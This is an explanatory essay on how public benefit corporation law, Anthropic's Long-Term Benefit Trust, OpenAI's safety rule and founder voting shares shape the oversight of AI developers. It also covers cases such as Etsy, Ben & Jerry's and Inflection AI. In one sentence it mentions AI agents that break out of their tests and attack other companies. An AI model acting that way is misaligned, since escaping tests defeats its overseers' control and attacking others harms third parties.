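OpenAI's directors could not consider the $1 billion, because their rule on safety and security lets them consider only the mission, but Anthropic's directors could weigh it against the danger. Anthropic told investors that its directors must apply the standard three-way balance, and gave its specific public benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The cover pages of its prospectus, which summarise the company's structure, mention no separate rule for safety.

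OpenAI's stricter rule was a response to the weakness of the standard form. Before the recapitalization, *Not For Private Gain* warned that a PBC's directors would have no overriding duty to the mission unless the charter imposed one. The attorneys general obtained such a duty, but only on safety and security matters.

A stockholder might also challenge OpenAI's rule. The PBC statute requires boards to weigh stockholders' financial interests and contains no express exception for safety. The California Attorney General's memorandum describes the rule as consistent with Section 141(a), a general provision of Delaware company law that lets a charter change how a board manages the company. No court has decided whether a charter can use that provision to remove part of the balancing duty. Investors who bought shares under the existing charter would have trouble claiming that the rule surprised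 them, but the rule could still be invalid.

### Measuring a benefit to humanity

MPower can count the students it has helped, but Anthropic has no comparable measure of long-term benefit to humanity. Experts told ABC News that the company has wide leeway to decide how to assess that benefit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come if the public benefit became costly. She also described a Silicon Valley "bubble" in which people really think their work is good for humanity.

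Directors may be sincere and still judge themselves too kindly, especially if they also choose how their performance is measured. A "long-term" purpose makes their judgment harder to challenge. A board could defend a great deal of harm today by pointing to diseases that AI might cure in twenty years, and no stockholder could prove it wrong in time to matter.

The best defence of a vague purpose is that directors need discretion to deal with unforeseen dangers. A charter written in 2021 that defined harmful AI as a chatbot producing false or offensive text would not have covered agents that break out of their tests and attack other companies. A stockholder vote to update the charter could be slow or fail. Managers might also focus on a fixed target and neglect whatever it left out.

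This is a good argument for a broad purpose, but not for vague reporting. A PBC's board can change the objectives and standards in its reports without amending the charter. An AI developer could therefore report how many serious incidents it had, how long outside experts tested each model and which launches it delayed, then revise these measures as the technology changed.

Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* recommends using OpenAI's charter to explain what makes AGI safe and what it means for everyone to benefit. The public could read those commitments, and managers could not quietly drop them. A charter is a good place for lasting promises, such as outside testing before every major release, but not for technical limits that may be obsolete within a year.

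## How have benefit corporations held up under takeovers and market pressure?

Public benefit corporations (PBCs) have had little trouble raising money, and several have sold shares to the public. But when a company's mission has come under pressure, the legal form has made little visible difference. The outcome has depended mostly on who held the votes, what was in the contracts and whether the staff stayed.

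### Raising money

Investors have funded Delaware PBCs even though the directors can put other people's interests ahead of investors' interests. Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, looked for every Delaware PBC that received early-stage investment between 2013 and 2019. They found 295, which had raised over $2.5 billion in 707 funding rounds. Most of the largest investors were ordinary profit-seeking funds, such as Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz.

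PBCs raised less per round, with a median of $2 million against $2.9 million for ordinary companies. The gap was wider in later-stage rounds, at $5 million against $21 million. The comparison covers only investors who had backed at least one PBC, so it leaves out any who refused to consider them.

In *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, Chen and Mezzanotti (2026) used a larger sample, the roughly 6,000 PBCs registered in Delaware by the end of 2024. They found that 11.2% of PBC start-ups raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of other start-ups. The gap shrank to 2.9 percentage points when they left out companies that became PBCs later and compared companies formed in the same year. The average PBC round was also slightly larger than other companies'. This differs from the earlier finding, probably in part because Dorff and colleagues compared PBCs only with companies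 backed by the same investors.

Investors seem to accept the form willingly. Among companies that both converted to a PBC and raised venture capital, nearly 80% converted in or after the quarter of their first venture round, when investors could usually have blocked the change.

PBC status can help a company find sympathetic investors, but their support can fade. Chen and Mezzanotti found that venture firms became 13 percentage points more likely to back a PBC in a given year after raising a fund with social aims. When states told public pension funds to consider only financial returns, PBCs' share of local venture deals fell by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 1.2%.

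Both studies measure funding, which is weak evidence of whether PBCs behave better. Chen and Mezzanotti did find that PBCs were more likely than other companies to file patents for green technology. This does not show that the form changed anyone's behaviour, because founders who care about the environment may be more likely to choose it.

### Reports and charters

*An Early Report on Benefits Reports* (Murray, 2015) found that fewer than 10% of a sample of benefit corporations had produced the report that their state's statute required. None of the four statutes set an express penalty for failing to report. The companies were among the first to use the form, so compliance may have improved since. Researchers cannot easily repeat the count in Delaware, where PBCs need to show their reports only to stockholders.

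Publicly traded PBCs have also done little to protect their missions from their own stockholders. In *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, Dammann (2024) read the charters of all 19 companies, excluding one shell company, that had traded as PBCs by the end of 2023. Only four required a supermajority to drop PBC status or change the public benefit. Most of the others required a supermajority to change other parts of the charter, so their lawyers knew how to write such a rule. Nine had shares with unequal voting rights, which can protect a mission as long as the founders believe in it.

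Dammann explains that this weakness matters in a takeover because the more profit a PBC gives up for its public benefit, the more a buyer can gain by ending that sacrifice. Suppose a PBC could earn $100 million a year but gives up $30 million of that for its public benefit. If investors value companies at ten times their profits, this one is worth $700 million. A buyer could pay a 30% premium, or $910 million, turn the company into an ordinary corporation, end the spending and own a business worth $1 billion.

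The MPower ruling makes it easier for a PBC's board to refuse such an offer, but stockholders who want the money can elect directors who will accept it. Fisch and Solomon, two law professors, doubt that PBCs will behave very differently from ordinary companies, because stockholders hold the same powers in both.

So far, stockholders have rarely used those powers to abandon the form. Chen and Mezzanotti found that no venture-backed PBC had converted back to an ordinary corporation before or around going public. That is encouraging, but it does not show what stockholders would do if the public benefit became expensive.

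### Etsy and Veeva

Too few companies have adopted or dropped the form while their shares were trading to provide good statistical evidence on how share prices react. Dammann counted three such adoptions by the end of 2023. Individual companies and stockholder votes offer better evidence.

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, was a certified B Corp when it went public in 2015, but it was legally an ordinary Delaware corporation. To keep the certification, it had to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), which then required approval from the holders of two-thirds of its shares.

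In May 2017 a hedge fund with about 2% of Etsy's stock publicly demanded lower spending and urged the board to consider selling the company. The board replaced the chief executive, and within two months Etsy had announced plans to cut about a fifth of its staff. That November Etsy said it would let its B Corp certification lapse instead of converting to a benefit corporation.

Etsy's B Corp certification was a private label, so it gave the company's mission no legal protection. Becoming a PBC earlier would probably not have changed much. It would have given the directors a better defence in court, but the hedge fund did not need to sue. The fund had influence because other stockholders might agree with it and vote the directors out.

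In 2021 Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, became the first publicly traded company to convert to a public benefit corporation, with the support of 99% of the votes, according to ImpactAlpha. Its general counsel, Josh Faddis, had met its 20 largest investors beforehand. In an interview quoted by The National Law Review, he described the reaction of many of them as "almost pent-up demand".

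Other votes that year suggest that managers' support was decisive. Stockholders proposed converting 15 companies to PBCs, and every company recommended voting against the proposal. Most of the proposals won only 1–3% of the vote, and the most popular, at the review site Yelp, won nearly 12%, according to Faegre Drinker's *Shareholder proposals requesting conversion to public benefit corporations*.

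Veeva's investors also had little to fear. Before the vote, Veeva told stockholders that its public benefits were to make its customers' industries more productive and to create good jobs. A profitable software company would want to do both anyway. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Veeva Systems converts to a public benefit corporation* (2021) quotes an executive saying that "nothing will change from an operations perspective". The vote shows that investors will accept a PBC when they expect its mission not to reduce their returns.

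### Five companies on the stock market

Consumer brands and technology companies have had very different results as publicly traded PBCs.

| Company | First traded | What happened | Likely main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital Farms (eggs and butter) | 2020 | Sales rose from about $140 million in 2019 to over $600 million in 2024 | Customers paid more for pasture-raised eggs |
| Lemonade (insurance) | 2020 | Shares lost over 90% of their value between early 2021 and 2023, then partly recovered | Heavy losses; investors turned against unprofitable technology companies |
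| Coursera (online courses) | 2021 | Shares fell from $33 at the public offering to under $10; it agreed in 2025 to merge with a rival, Udemy | Slower growth |
| Warby Parker (glasses) | 2021 | Shares lost most of their value within about a year, though sales kept growing | Losses and the same fall in technology shares |
| Allbirds (shoes) | 2021 | Sales fell by about a third between 2022 and 2024; it agreed in 2026 to sell its shoe brand for about $39 million | Weak demand and a failed expansion |

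PBC status is a poor explanation for these results. Ordinary companies that went public in the same boom also lost much of their value. Vital Farms thrived while Allbirds shrank, though both were PBCs that charged more for products they presented as ethical.

Vital Farms had the easiest mission to keep, because customers were paying for it. In 2021, some customers who doubted the company's claims about how it treated its hens sued under consumer protection law rather than the PBC statute, which gives customers no right to sue.

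A public benefit purpose such as protecting the environment does not tie a company to any line of business. Allbirds, for example, agreed to sell its shoe brand and then announced a plan to supply computing power for AI.

### Ben & Jerry's

Some PBCs belong to larger companies. Campbell Soup bought the baby-food maker Plum Organics, and the food group Danone turned its American business into a PBC, according to *PBCs and the Pursuit of Corporate Good* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022). The parent is then the only stockholder, so nobody else can sue if the directors neglect the public benefit.

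The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's tried to solve this problem by contract when the consumer goods company Unilever bought it for $326 million in 2000. The sale agreement let it keep a board with a majority of independent directors, who were to protect its social mission and the integrity of the brand. They could choose their own successors and go to court to enforce the agreement. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. Ben & Jerry's later became a benefit corporation, according to Dorff and colleagues, but only the contract gave the independent directors any power over Unilever.

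The arrangement went two decades without a serious public conflict. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the brand's Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling there. The independent board sued, but a judge refused to block the sale and the two sides settled that December. The board sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of stopping the company from speaking out on Gaza and, in a later complaint, from criticizing Donald Trump.

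Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which now owns Ben & Jerry's. Magnum introduced new rules for the Ben & Jerry's board, including a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which ended Anuradha Mittal's long tenure as its independent chair.

In June 2026 Ben & Jerry's co-founder Ben Cohen accused Magnum of destroying the brand's future by stopping it from criticising Trump. Magnum replied that the brand was still a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum*, 2026). The next month the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charity, said a loss of funding had put its operations at risk. Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the charity (Harvey, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026).

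A federal judge dismissed major parts of the Ben & Jerry's board's lawsuit against Unilever on August 21, according to *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (Claims Journal, 2026). Claims about payments and governance survived, and Magnum replaced Unilever as the defendant, according to *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026). *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) quotes Cohen as saying the dispute was about whether the company would "continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with".

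News of three new independent directors, with experience in areas such as civil rights and free speech, came ten days after the ruling (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). The board still exists, and its new members may turn out to be as outspoken as the old ones. In September Magnum accused Mittal of abusive behaviour and of fostering a toxic culture, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). If that is true, Magnum could have had reasons unrelated to activism for wanting a new chair.

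The contract did more for the mission than benefit corporation status could have, because it gave named people the right to sue. They used that right to win one settlement and keep part of a second case going. But the owner controlled the budget and the chief executive, and was able to change the rules on who could stay on the board. An independent safety board at an AI developer would have the same weakness if the company could cut off its funding or remove its members.

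### Inflection AI

Inflection AI is the closest precedent for a PBC that develops advanced AI. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. It built a chatbot called Pi and in 2023 raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees to run its consumer AI business. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models and partly for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection's investors reportedly got back somewhat more than they had put in. Inflection continued under a new chief executive and switched to selling AI to businesses.

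Microsoft gained most of what a buyer would want from Inflection without buying its shares. Inflection's stockholders would have had a vote on a merger or a sale of substantially all the company's assets. But Inflection kept its models and only licensed them, so its board could approve the licence on its own.

Employees can resign from a PBC as they can from any other company, and California, where Inflection was based, does not enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. Once the founders left, they had no legal duty to pursue Inflection's mission.

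Stockholders with at least 2% of the shares could have sued the directors for failing to balance the company's three interests. They might also have challenged Hoffman's part in the decision, since he sat on the boards of both Inflection and Microsoft. But the investors, including Microsoft, had just recovered their money and had little reason to sue. The directors could also have argued that $650 million was better for everyone than losing the staff without payment. Pi's users had no standing to sue, and no attorney general had the special power over Inflection that the attorneys general of California and Delaware have over OpenAI's charity.

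If a charity or trust had controlled Inflection's board, it could have refused to license the models or to give up the right to sue. Refusing might have made the deal less attractive to Microsoft, but it would not have kept the researchers at Inflection. The company could then have lost both its staff and the money from the deal.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that hiring Inflection's team and licensing its technology amounted to a merger, but cleared the deal because it was unlikely to reduce competition much. Germany's Federal Cartel Office also regarded the deal as a merger in principle, but said in November 2024 that it could not review it because Inflection lacked substantial operations in Germany. Both regulators could have examined a deal involving an ordinary company in the same way, and neither decision depended on whether Inflection could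 still serve its public benefit.

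## How does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust work, and what has it done?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors and can remove them, and the board appoints the chief executive. This is a stronger power than the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had, who could sue the brand's owner but could not replace the people who ran it. There is no publicly known case of the trustees opposing Anthropic's management.

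### A trust with no beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, someone hands property to trustees, who must manage it carefully for named beneficiaries, such as the giver's children. The trustees may not use the property for themselves. If they break these duties, the beneficiaries can sue. Courts traditionally refused to uphold most trusts without beneficiaries because nobody could enforce the trustees' duties.

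The main exception was the charitable trust, which serves a public purpose such as relieving poverty. Its purpose must be wholly charitable, and a state attorney general can enforce the trust on the public's behalf.

Delaware also allows purpose trusts, which have no beneficiaries and need not be charitable. The trustees owe their duties to the purpose in the trust agreement, which can also name the people who may enforce the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that the LTBT has the same purpose as the company. Its trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its public benefit. Because stockholders' returns are part of that purpose, the LTBT probably could not have qualified as a charitable trust.

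The lawyers who designed the LTBT wrote in a 2023 post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. The post does not describe any such right for the public or an attorney general.

Investors have the clearest right to sue the trustees, which is a weakness because the LTBT is supposed to restrain the company and its investors. If the trustees ignored a dangerous model, the investors who could sue them would also stand to profit from the model. Investors are more likely to sue trustees for being too cautious, and the trust's purpose would give them an argument, since the trustees must take stockholders' returns into account. By contrast, two attorneys general supervise OpenAI's charity.

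### From one director to four

The trust's power comes from Class T stock, which only the trust holds. When Anthropic created this stock in 2023, it planned for the trust to elect one of the company's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised set amounts of money. The trust was to elect a majority within four years.

Anthropic gave two reasons for going slowly. It wanted time to correct an experimental design. It also thought that a young company often works best with few people to consult, but that a mature company with more effect on society needs more checks.

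The board now has seven seats, and the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, according to Zinner. The trust holds a single Class T share, which is enough to elect those directors because Class T votes separately from all other classes. The share carries no claim on profits and, according to Anthropic's registration statement, no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally.

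The trustees have no authority to run the business. In 2023 Anthropic said it did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It wanted them to focus on extreme events, for instance by making sure the company's leaders had an incentive to protect future models from attacks by foreign governments.

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model that the trustees consider too dangerous. The trustees cannot order a delay, but they can take their concerns to the directors. The four directors the trust elects could outvote the other three and tell the chief executive to wait, or dismiss him if he refused. If those directors sided with the managers, the trustees could remove them and elect others. The new directors would still have to use their own judgment, because a Delaware director may not simply follow the instructions of whoever elected them.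 The managers could also release the model before the trustees found replacements.

Directors the trust has elected can block important decisions, but the summary of the trust's powers in Anthropic's registration statement mentions no veto for the trust itself. The press has sometimes described the trust as stronger than this. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that the trust can block important decisions.

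The trust has a right to advance notice of some decisions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's charter required the company to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of its shares changed hands. This gives trustees a chance to persuade or replace directors before the deal closes. Both examples involve transferring control of the technology or the company, so they would not cover an ordinary product launch.

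### Who the trustees are and what they can find out

The trust has five seats for voting trustees. A Delaware trust institution also serves as an administrative trustee, with narrow duties that keep the trust under Delaware law. Anthropic's board chose the first five voting trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen new trustees by majority vote. They must notify the board's nominating committee in advance, and under the terms described in 2023 they also had to consult the directors and the chief executive.

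Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed any number of times. The lawyers who designed the trust said that short terms would make the trustees evaluate one another often. Short terms also make it easy to drop a trustee who is competent but difficult. But the other trustees decide on reappointments, so managers who wanted to remove a critic would have to persuade a majority of them.

The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, according to Anthropic (2026). This makes them more independent than most company directors, who are usually paid partly in stock, but it does not remove every financial motive. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026. He left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026). There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced anything he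 did as a trustee. Still, trustees who know they might later work for the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers.

The trustees also depend on Anthropic for information. A contract lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but this right is useful only if they know what to ask for. The company may refuse on certain reasonable grounds, such as protecting customers' confidential data or avoiding work that would cost far more than it could be worth to the trust.

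Most of the trustees have demanding jobs elsewhere. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Unless the trustees have expert staff, they will usually learn about a problem inside Anthropic only when someone at the company tells them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the same difficulty.

### The nominating committee and the employees' vote

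Anthropic redesigned its share structure when it went public in November 2026. A new Class F share gives the seven co-founders control of the general stockholder vote, which fills the three board seats the trust does not. The trust kept its four seats, but the founders and employees gained some influence over how it fills them.

Part of that influence comes from an exemption in Nasdaq's rules, which normally require independent directors to choose or recommend board candidates. The exemption applies to a "controlled company", in which one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the nominating committee.

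Nasdaq's exemption suits a company with a dominant owner, who would choose the directors anyway. Anthropic's dominant voter is a trust meant to be independent of management, but the exemption has allowed a founder to join the committee that is told in advance about new trustees.

The committee can also reportedly put some of the trust's director choices to an employee vote. For this purpose, Anthropic has created Class E stock, which it will issue to employees other than the co-founders. The stock has no economic rights and carries votes on only a few matters. Employees lose it if they join a rival, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

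Accounts describe the employees' role differently. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the new stock would carry tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Zinner, who used the final prospectus, reports that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

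An extra approval for even one seat matters because the trust's majority is only one seat. If the disputed seat stayed empty, the board would have three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen in the general vote. The trustees might then choose a candidate the founders liked to avoid a long fight over one they did not.

Consulting employees makes sense because they know far more than outsiders about how the company treats safety, and they could stop the trustees from making a foolish appointment. But many of them own ordinary shares, which could lose value if a new director favoured delaying products, and they would be voting on a candidate whom their managers might oppose. Employees may therefore be a more reliable check on careless trustees than on the founders.

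### What the public can now read

Until October 2026, Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. It pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not disclosed the details. On October 7, 2026, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the agreement.

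Anthropic did so on October 26. Rijo's inventory of the 33 exhibits to the registration statement includes the trust agreement, the founders' agreement, the company's charter and bylaws, an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including prices and the revenue targets on which some of Google's funding depends.

Two other documents are harder to trace. The charter that loops examined mentioned a voting agreement that the trust seemed to be party to, and loops suggested that it might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Rijo's inventory lists no document with that name. Private companies often end such agreements when they go public, so this one may no longer apply. The inventory also lists no separate contract on the trustees' access to information, although the trust agreement could include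 terms on this.

The complaint about secret rules is therefore largely out of date, but the public still knows little about what the trustees do under them. The trustees have not published their votes, their advice to managers or any requests that the company refused.

### The record since 2021

| Date | Event | Directors elected by the trust |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Anthropic's founders write an early version of the trust into their first investment documents | 0 |
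| 2023 | Anthropic creates Class T and names five trustees: Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson | 0 |
| December 2023 to April 2024 | Matheny and then Christiano leave the trust | 0 |
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps, a software executive, joins the board | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins the board | 2 |
| June 2025 | Fontaine becomes a trustee | 2 |
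| January 2026 | Cuéllar becomes a trustee | 2 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, joins the board | 3 |
| Spring 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joins the board | 4 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns from the board | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve, becomes a trustee | 3 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves the trust to work for Anthropic | 3 |
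| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, becomes a trustee | 3 |

Anthropic had scheduled the trust's first election of a director for 2023, but Kreps did not join the board until May 2024. The trust also went more than a year without replacing Matheny and Christiano, which left it with three trustees. It had three trustees again in late summer 2026, and one of the five seats was still empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

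Directors elected by the trust became a majority when Narasimhan joined, as Anthropic announced at the time. This was well within the four-year limit. The majority ended when Kreps resigned in May. The trust had still not filled the seat by October 7, according to loops, who presumes that Kreps had a conflict of interest.

For at least those five months, the trust's directors held three of the six occupied seats. The charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. In that period, Anthropic confidentially filed the first draft of its registration statement and planned the founders' special share. The trust was entitled to a board majority but did not have one while the company was making some of its most important decisions about control.

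That does not show that the trustees objected to the new structure or that a fourth director would have voted against it. Amodei might not have been allowed to break a tie over his own voting rights. The trustees have not publicly explained the delay, but they may have had trouble finding someone who was free of conflicts and willing to join a company that was about to go public.

There is no public record of the trust removing a director, rejecting a proposal from management or objecting to the release of a model. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series, ends with a commentary of about two pages from the trust. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it, since Delaware does not require a public report. But the company wrote the main assessment of its own progress, and the trust's short commentary is a modest form of public oversight.

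### Is the trust weak, or just quiet?

In 2023 Anthropic described the trust as "a different kind of stockholder", one that would make most of the board answerable to people with no financial interest in the share price. Directors who know this should weigh the public benefit more seriously in every decision. A veto would cover only the kinds of decision its drafters had foreseen.

The same argument can explain why there is so little public evidence of the trust acting. Boards of ordinary companies pay close attention to stockholders because stockholders can remove directors, even though they seldom do. If a trustee privately raised a concern and the directors delayed a model in response, there would be no public dispute. Managers might also be more candid with trustees if they did not expect the press to report their disagreements.

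Outsiders have little way to tell whether the trustees have ever disagreed with management, or whether managers have ignored them. The OpenAI Foundation's record is slightly better documented, but only because Musk's lawsuit produced testimony about delays that its safety committee had requested. The lack of similar evidence about Anthropic therefore does not show that its trustees have done less.

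OpenAI's committee can also act more directly, by halting a release itself. Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and removing a director shortly before a major launch would alarm investors and staff. Trustees might reasonably save that step for an emergency and let smaller problems pass. However, the trustees are not responsible for running Anthropic, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

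The trust's appointments are the best public evidence of how it uses its power. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance but not for AI safety, and its membership supports that view. Christiano, the safety researcher who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, left the trust in 2024. None of the four trustees in October 2026 had built a career in AI safety research, although Anthropic tells investors that the trust is meant to include expertise in that field. Most of the directors the trust has chosen are experienced business executives.

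Those executives may still be good choices. A company worth more than a trillion dollars needs directors who can question its accounts and, if necessary, dismiss its chief executive. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he is used to an industry where companies must prove a product is safe before selling it. He and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, so the trust chose every member of the committee closest to its mission. Their ability to judge a technical dispute about a model's behaviour depends on the advice they get, much of which will come from Anthropic's own staff.

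Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The trustees are better placed than most directors to pass that test, because they would not lose any of their own money. But they would need four directors willing to vote for the pause. The board seat that stood empty from May 2026 until at least early October is a stronger reason for doubt than the trustees' silence, because a trust can influence a company privately but not through a director it has not appointed.

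## Does founder voting control protect a mission?

Founders who hold most of a company's votes can refuse investors' demands, so they can protect its mission as long as they believe in it. If they stop believing in it, other stockholders cannot outvote them. Zuckerberg and Musk can each choose their company's whole board. Anthropic's seven co-founders control the vote for only three of its seven directors, because the trust elects the rest.

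### Ten votes per share

A company with dual-class shares, such as Meta, usually gives the public one vote per share and its founders ten.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares. Its founder owns 10 million, which carry ten votes each, and the other 90 million carry one vote each. The founder has 10% of the shares but 100 million of the 190 million votes, or 52.6%. With ten votes per founder share, a founder who owns a fraction e of the shares has 10e/(10e + 1 − e) of the votes. That is more than half whenever e exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%.

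Zuckerberg's 13.6% of Meta gives him 61% of the votes by this formula, close to the roughly 60% that the trading platform Webull reports.

With ten-vote shares, a founder's control still depends on the size of his stake. The shares normally become one-vote shares when he sells them. If the founder in the example sold 2 million shares, he would fall to 46.5% of the votes and lose his majority. Issuing new shares to investors also reduces his share of the votes.

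### Anthropic's Class F share

Anthropic's founders keep their voting majority on general matters when the company issues more shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class F as a single share that always carries 50.1% of the votes on those matters and has no economic rights. Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders, holds the share. In November, Anthropic and some existing stockholders sold 1.127 billion Class A shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026), and the founders' 50.1% did not change.

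The seven co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to Lichtenberg, or roughly a tenth of the company in total. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company. The table shows how many votes they would have had with ordinary ten-vote shares if every other share carried one vote.

| Founders' combined stake | Votes with ten-vote shares | Votes from Class F |
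|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 50.1% |
| 10% (roughly their stake now) | 53% | 50.1% |
| 5% | 34% | 50.1% |
| 2% (after the pledged gifts) | 17% | 50.1% |

With ten-vote shares, the founders would have had to choose between keeping their pledges and keeping control. Class F lets them do both.

Founder LLC can use its votes to fill three board seats and to pass or defeat stockholder proposals. Most mergers need approval from a majority of the votes, so the founders can block a sale of the company. They cannot force one, because the board has to agree to a merger first.

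Investors also lost control of a board seat under the new structure. Before the public offering, common stockholders elected two directors and investors with voting preferred stock elected a third, according to loops. The founders now control the vote for all three. Zinner reports that Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic but hold non-voting Class N shares.

A majority of Founder LLC's members decides how it votes. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four founders can therefore control the company's general vote. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

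If no majority of the founders agrees, Founder LLC's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so ordinary stockholders decide the outcome. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If Class A holders vote 60% to 40% in favour, Founder LLC's votes divide the same way and the proposal passes.

Class F lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board will then divide into groups with staggered terms. Until Class F lapses, the remaining founders keep the full 50.1%. If only three were left, two of them could direct that 50.1%.

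Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked its stockholders to approve extra votes for its seven co-founders before it went public. The change would have been hard to make later, because American stock exchanges have barred listed companies since 1994 from reducing existing stockholders' voting rights.

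### Founder control at other developers

Musk has much more power at SpaceX, which includes xAI. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports that he owns about 42% of the company but controls more than 80% of the votes.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, own most of its ten-vote shares. Other investors hold shares with one vote or none. Together the founders have about half the votes, so neither can control the company alone. If they disagreed, the other stockholders could decide the outcome.

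Murati reportedly had a deciding vote on the board of Thinking Machines Lab, which would let her settle business decisions directly instead of replacing directors. No founder of OpenAI is publicly known to have extra votes. Extra votes would be of limited use there anyway, because only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint directors.

### How dual-class companies perform

Dual-class shares used to be unusual. About 7% of the American companies that went public in 2000 had them, compared with 41% (37 of 90) in 2025, according to Ritter (2026) in *Initial Public Offerings*. Among technology companies, the 2025 figure was 48%.

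Investors in those technology companies have done well. Ritter compared companies that went public between 1980 and 2024 with similar companies that were already publicly traded. Over three years, the 309 dual-class technology companies beat their matches by an average of 18.6 percentage points, while technology companies with a single class of shares trailed theirs by 2.4 points. Outside technology, dual-class companies trailed their matches by 12.1 points and single-class companies by 13.8.

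These figures do not show that unequal votes cause good returns. Founders of promising companies can demand more control because investors compete to fund them. Adams and Ferreira describe research finding that founders were more likely to get control when private investors had more money to spend, which supports this explanation. Founder-controlled dual-class companies rose from 3% of public offerings in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–2019.

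The advantage also seems to fade as companies age. In a study that Adams and Ferreira review, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste matched 563 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones and compared their Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. At the end of the year they went public, dual-class companies averaged 3.20 and their matches 2.81. Dual-class companies kept the higher average through the sixth year, then fell about 0.2 below their matches. Only dual-class companies with relatively young founders in top positions had the early advantage.

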